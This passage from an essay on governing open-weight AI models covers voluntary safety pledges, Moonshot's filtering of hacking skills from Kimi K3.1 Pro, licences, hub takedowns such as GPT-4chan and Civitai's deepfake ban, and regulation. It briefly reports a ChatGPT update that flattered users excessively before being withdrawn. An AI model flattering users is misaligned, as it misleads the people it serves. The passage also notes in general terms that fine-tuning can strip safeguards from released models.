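| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Gemma | Signed | No |
| Meta | Llama | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Signed | No |
| xAI | Early versions of Grok | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Phi | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Mistral | No | Signed |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX | No | Signed |
| Cohere | Command R | No | Signed |
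| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM | No | No |

OpenAI is the only major open-weight developer on both lists, and the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models are on neither. Anthropic also signed both but keeps its models closed. Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models, signed the Paris Call.

The published lists of Paris signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the call was still open to new signatories.

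The Paris text mentions open weights directly, but it requires little of the companies that release them. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of openness, but they don't commit to any particular action. They promise to be able to shut down only model operations "within their control", which excludes every copy that someone else has downloaded.

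It is also unclear who would check compliance. The signatories commit to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation, so the promise means little in a country without such standards. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the Canadian version's list of urgent priorities, but neither version creates a body to do it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

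The White House accord provides for more checking, with internal controls and independent audits among its four points, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the accord is self-regulation, as the phrase "morally binding" suggests, and a company that skipped an audit would face no legal penalty under it. The White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

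Companies' record on earlier promises is mixed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, but the average was just over half. The researchers could use only public information, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have scored badly. Outsiders could judge the Paris signatories more fairly if the companies publish their safety evaluations in a standard format, as they have promised. Even then, the scores would cover only companies, and most of the people who upload models with the safeguards removed are individuals who have not signed any commitments.

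## Enforcing norms on open-weight models

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before anyone else has a copy. Once the weights are public, other people can still intervene at a few points, but they can usually do less than the developer could have earlier.

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | How someone gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Leave dangerous material out of the data | Train the model further on that material |
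| Release | The developer | Attach licence terms, check who downloads the model, or keep it private | Ignore the terms, or get a copy from someone who passed the check |
| Hosting | A hub | Hide or remove the model | Upload it to another site |
| Use | Courts, employers and customers | Punish or avoid people they can identify | Stay anonymous, or work from another country |

### Training choices before release

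In October 2026 Moonshot AI deliberately made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. The model had steadily improved at breaking into software during the later stages of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

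The company compared this version with one trained on everything. Each model received the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, along with the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its own choosing, with the program's defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

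| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17). An attacker whose model fails on one flaw can usually try another.

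Hacking skills may be especially hard to remove by filtering training data, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also needed to find and fix security flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons. Filtering worked less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. The paper leaves open whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security.

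Anyone can also train a released model on the material its developer left out. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to increase the amount of training needed. That is still worth doing, because one person with a laptop can do much less training than a foreign intelligence service.

Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It considered the release acceptable because K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) broadly support this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three simulated networks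 as a closed model Anthropic released in June, five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

Under Moonshot's rule, the acceptable level of danger rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. The company could keep its promise every time and still publish a more dangerous model each year. Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws, but that lag may be shrinking. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

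OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, it trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI's baseline for comparison rises with each new release. If ten releases in a row are each 5% more capable than the last, capability grows by 63% in total, even though no single increase looks large.

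### Licences, gates and the "open source" label

A developer can attach conditions to a model when releasing it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model. According to TechInformed, certain businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products that exceed a set number of users or amount of revenue must display its branding. Neither condition applies to a company's internal use.

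Moonshot has a fair chance of enforcing these terms, because they apply to large companies that it can find and sue. A ban on surveillance or fraud is much harder to enforce, because the people most likely to break it will ignore legal threats. Audits by Jewitt and colleagues found that programmers who build applications on restricted models usually drop the restrictions.

A developer can also require people to identify themselves or get approval before downloading a model's files. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Restricting downloads may still be useful for a model that few people want badly enough to leak, and it gives the developer a list of early users.

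Developers can learn more about a model by offering it through their own service before releasing the weights, while they can still change or withdraw it. Moonshot did this only briefly, launching K3.1 Pro in its apps on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November.

The right to call a model "open source" could give developers another reason to behave well. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its Open Source AI Definition. A qualifying system must let people do four things without asking permission:

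- use it for any purpose
- study how it works
- modify it for any purpose
- share it, with or without changes

Developers must also provide the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data. Some free-software developers wanted OSI to require the data itself.

Meta called its Llama models open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) disagreed, partly because Meta's licence forbids some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and kept using the term. OSI doesn't own the term, so it could object but couldn't make Meta stop.

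A model's licence doesn't settle whether the model is open. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) sorted OSI's own examples into open, partially open and closed models, and found the Apache licence in all three groups. They classed Grok and Mixtral as closed, though both carried the licence.

The open-source label would do little for safety norms even if everyone respected it. An open-source system must allow any use, so a developer who bans surveillance can't qualify without removing the ban. The definition is more helpful on transparency, which users don't seem to insist on. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

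### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had its first well-known removal case in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He used the result, GPT-4chan, to post on the board more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face for anyone to download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) notes that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case.

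Its staff and users argued about the model on the model's own page, in a discussion that KCramer opened under the title *Decision to Post*:

1. A doctor who researched safety proposed making people register and describe their research before they could download the model, as they do for some medical data.
2. Kilcher asked her for one concrete harm that people couldn't already cause with older free models.
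3. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but allowed the model to stay. Its page had to carry clear warnings, and visitors could no longer try it on the site. He thought researchers could learn from it.
4. Other users replied that warnings wouldn't stop anyone from automating harassment. They wanted the model taken down at least until a gate was ready.
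5. Hugging Face rushed out a gate, and soon blocked access completely.

By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022). One user put a copy on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same discussion.

The argument went fairly well, considering that the site had no rules. Staff explained themselves in public, listened to critics and changed their minds. But they alone made the decision, and Kilcher had no formal way to appeal. Removing the page probably kept the model away from casual visitors, but it couldn't stop anyone willing to follow a link.

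### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai, the hub for image models, had long defended models of real people, although many users made sexual pictures with them. It changed its policy in spring 2025 under pressure from payment firms. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes a first round of bans on self-harm content and certain sexual content. Civitai also barred users from earning money from content showing real people.

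These changes didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai warned users that card payments would stop on the 23rd, but the processor left a day early, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). On 22 May, the site announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) says that new payment partners required this before they would continue talks, and also mentions new laws in the United States and Europe.

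The ban also covered innocent pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. A rule this broad is easy to apply, since moderators don't have to work out who consented to what. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent and might allow some models back.

Users had started copying the threatened models before the announcement, organising the work on Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had counted nearly 35,000 models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, so roughly one in seven reappeared there. Many others probably became harder to find, and the ban may well have spared some women. Some creators also moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions that July, also because of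 payment firms.

In October, Civitai launched a separate site with card payments and no sexual content, and kept its original site "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). Payment firms had changed the hub's rules within weeks, which years of complaints from other people had failed to do. They could do so because Civitai needed their service, much as a foundation needs its largest sponsor. But payment firms are unelected, and they can force a site to remove lawful pictures they find embarrassing as well as deepfakes.

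### How concentrated models and hosting are

A hub can do more about a model if most people get their models there. Hugging Face is the main site for open-weight models worldwide. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses its full download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per model per day. Of 1.88 million models, 2,875 accounted for 49.6% of about 2.2 billion downloads.

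Half of all downloads come from 0.15% of the models, few enough for people to check by hand. Ten reviewers who each checked two models a day would finish in about seven months. If they made sure each model had a licence text, a list of sources and a useful description, those downloads would come with proper documentation.

A small number of developers also account for a large share of downloads. For models created in the year to August 2025, the leading accounts were:

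| Account | Share of downloads | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Other developers' models, repackaged for ordinary computers |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% | DeepSeek's own models |
| comfy | 5.4% | Files for a popular image-making program |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Alibaba's own models |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the results. The ten largest accounts had 53.4% of the downloads, and their squared shares add up to 0.046. The smaller accounts can add at most another 0.010. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration, which here is between about 18 and 22. The study found that concentration had fallen for several years and then started to rise again in 2025.

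The top account on the list doesn't train its own large models. If it refused to repackage models that lacked documentation, developers who want a wide audience would have a strong reason to document theirs. But a model that exists in several repackaged versions is harder to remove.

Harmful models are probably among the less popular ones. More than a million models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they account for only 2.4% of all downloads. A hub could reasonably ignore most of them when it checks documentation. But a deepfake model of a particular schoolgirl can do harm with only one user, so a hub that wants to catch it has to search the whole collection.

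Hugging Face also can't reach everyone. L-Squared reported in *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that in 2023 the site was inaccessible in China without special software. Chinese developers also have their own large hub, Alibaba's ModelScope. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

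### After the download

If a closed model turns out to be harmful, its developer can withdraw it. OpenAI did so in April 2025, restoring the previous version of ChatGPT after an update made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI couldn't have recalled its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

Other people can then only damage the reputation of those responsible or take them to court. Reputation matters to a company such as Moonshot, which wants business customers and good relations with governments. It matters far less to someone who uploads a model from a throwaway account.

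The law can punish some people who misuse a model. The US Take It Down Act, which took effect in the week of Civitai's ban, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gives websites 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid complaint. The Act covers the images but not the models that produce them, so victims usually have to find an image before they can use the law.

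### Why one breach can be enough

Suppose 100 developers each keep a norm with probability 0.99, independently of one another. On average, 99 of them keep it. The chance that all of them do is much lower:

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (100 times) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Whether this is good enough depends on what a single breach does.

| Norm | Effect of one breach | Result of 99% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the models you build on | One developer misses out on credit | Nearly everyone gets credit |
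| Don't publish deepfake models of private people | One person suffers | Far fewer victims, but no help to those who remain |
| Don't publish a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | Anyone can copy the model | A 63% chance that the model gets out anyway |

For a 95% chance that nobody breaks the third norm, each developer's chance of breaking it could be no more than about 1 in 1,950. Developers face the decision again with every new generation of models. If the chance of getting through one generation without a breach is 37%, the chance of getting through three is about 5%.

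The independence assumption is too simple. Developers who share a standard may all keep to it or all breach it, and if they always acted alike, the chance of no breach would be 99%. Competition can also spread breaches, since a company has less reason to hold back a model after a rival publishes a similar one.

The number of people who could break the norm also matters a lot. If only ten companies can afford to train a sufficiently capable model, and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping the norm, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. But once one of them publishes the weights, thousands of people can remove the safeguards. Norms about what to train and release are therefore much more likely to be kept than norms about what to do with a model afterwards.

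Even well-meaning developers can release a model they shouldn't. Suppose ten companies honestly estimate how dangerous a release would be, and each publishes if its estimate is low enough. The company that publishes first will tend to be one that underestimated the danger. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016, and suggested that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group instead of relying on their own judgement.

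### Other differences from the federations

When an AA treasurer accepts a gift from a brewery, the other members bear much of the harm, and they can object at the next business meeting. The woman in a deepfake doesn't belong to the group where somebody shared the model used to make it. She may not know that the group exists, and its members lose nothing if they ignore her.

Developers may also have no lasting group whose approval they want. Choksi and colleagues collected 1,122,334 models from Hugging Face and found comments or proposed changes on only 8.5% of them. Most of the communities that formed soon lost interest as newer models appeared. Some moved from one model to the next, and a few lasted. People who maintain a program together for years get to know each other, but developers rarely update a model after release, so they have less reason to stay in touch.

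Anonymity weakens peer pressure further. In the punishment experiments, players could see what each member had contributed. Hubs record which account uploaded a file, but one person can open several accounts. A hub could let people build a reputation under a cryptographic key, as Debian does, without asking for their real names.

Finally, the federations can usually reverse a bad decision. Wikipedia's editors can restore an article, and Toronto's intergroup could put the agnostic groups back on its list. With open-weight models, a good appeal procedure can correct an unfair removal, but nobody can reverse a reckless release of the weights.

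### A federation of developers and hubs

Some of the federations' methods could still work for open-weight models. If Hugging Face, Civitai and a number of developers wanted to form a federation, they could borrow a rule for each of its main tasks:

| Task | Possible rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Publish models that others can trace and check; three-quarters of voters must approve a change | Debian's Social Contract |
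| Membership | Anyone may publish, but voters need a year's good record under one cryptographic key | Debian's developers |
| Money | No member may pay more than a tenth of the budget | AA's limit on gifts |
| Decision-makers | Members elect a board, and one employer's staff may hold at most a quarter of the seats | Node.js |
| Rule-breakers | A warning, then loss of the search listing, then removal, with an appeal to people from another hub | Ostrom's graduated sanctions |
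| Politics | Comment only on laws about publishing or hosting models | The three-step test for outside issues |
| Takeovers | A separate body holds the name, and every hub keeps a copy of the shared records | Debian's divided assets |

The federation's purpose is deliberately narrow. A hobbyist who makes anime pictures and a company that trains a coding model can agree that people should know where a model came from. They would probably disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish, and the hobbyist would have little to contribute. The federation could leave that question to a smaller group of developers whose models are near the frontier. This group could change its safety tests by a simple majority, because the tests will soon be out of date.

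Hubs should start with their own software, which could insert the right licence text and credit the parent model automatically, since most developers follow the norms that a site handles for them. This needs no punishment and would probably improve compliance more than any new pledge.

Member hubs could also share a list of the models they have removed. A hub can compute a digital fingerprint of each file and refuse any upload that matches, which would have stopped Civitai's users from moving exact copies to Hugging Face. But even a small change to a file changes its fingerprint, so hubs would also need tools that compare the weights themselves. A shared list can also spread one hub's mistake to all the others, as it can among Mastodon servers. Each hub should therefore look at the evidence before removing anything, except for material such as child abuse images, where it should act at once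 and hear appeals later.

The board should also include outsiders, such as campaigners for victims of deepfakes and computer security experts. Otherwise the people who suffer most from a breach would have no vote. AA's board has seats for people who aren't alcoholics, though AA created them for other reasons.

Getting hubs to join would be difficult, because a hub that stays out can attract all the models that members refuse, along with the people who want them. The federation would have to offer something in return. Payment firms put pressure on hubs one at a time and with little warning. If the federation could persuade these firms to accept its standard, members would get reliable card payments and a chance to argue about the rules before they took effect. That might be worth more to a hub like Civitai than the extra uploads it would get by staying out.

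Hugging Face would be hard to control. Without it, the federation would cover too few downloads to matter, so Hugging Face could demand almost anything in return for joining. A limit on board seats wouldn't change that much, because the other members couldn't easily replace it. They could make it easier for users to leave Hugging Face by keeping up-to-date copies of the most popular models and their documentation.

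A successful federation would be good at getting developers to credit and document their work, and could make deepfake models somewhat harder to find. But it couldn't be relied on to prevent a single catastrophic release, because a determined developer could still publish weights on his own website.

### The case for binding law

That limit is the best reason to use the law. If one release can do lasting harm, a government shouldn't have to rely on every company holding back voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues propose standards that become stricter as models become more capable, with some models available only to verified users. They expect these standards to be voluntary at first and later written partly into law.

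A law could also be fairer to careful companies. OpenAI spent time testing gpt-oss while its rivals released similar models without showing comparable work. If every company had to run the tests, none would lose customers by running them. Outsiders would benefit too, because they can vote for legislators and sue under a statute but have no say in a hub's rules or a payment firm's contract.

Such a law could be fairly narrow. Only a few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, and governments can easily find them. Regulators could require these companies to test a model for hacking and weapons knowledge before release, including after attempts to remove its safeguards. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes have already jointly tested Kimi K3. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, and a licensing authority would presumably want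 to know that before the weights were released.

### The case for leaving communities alone

The case against a broader law is strong. Most people who publish models are hobbyists or researchers, and many couldn't meet a legal duty to prove their models safe. Heavier rules on public hubs would probably also lead more people to share models only in private groups, as some creators interviewed by Kang and colleagues already do. Outsiders would then find it harder to see what people were making.

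Restrictions on release would also prevent useful work. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Hugging Face at first let GPT-4chan stay up for a similar reason, and a law written during that scandal might have banned useful research on hate speech. Hospitals and small companies can also run an open-weight model without sending private data to a supplier.

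Legislators can also get the threshold wrong, or fail to update it. A rule based on what was dangerous in 2023 would cover many ordinary models now. Communities can change their rules faster, though Civitai's history suggests they sometimes do so only under outside pressure.

These arguments work best for ordinary models and for norms such as attribution, where a few breaches do little harm. They are much weaker for the few companies about to publish the world's most capable models. The law could reasonably require safety tests from those companies and punish people who make or publish sexual deepfakes, while leaving credit, documentation and most licensing to developers and hubs.

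National laws would still leave a gap, because an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. But the Chinese government may set limits on Moonshot. In October 2026, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting the export of tools that help find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If Chinese officials decided that publishing a capable open-weight model counts as an export, they could block a release that no hub or federation could have stopped.
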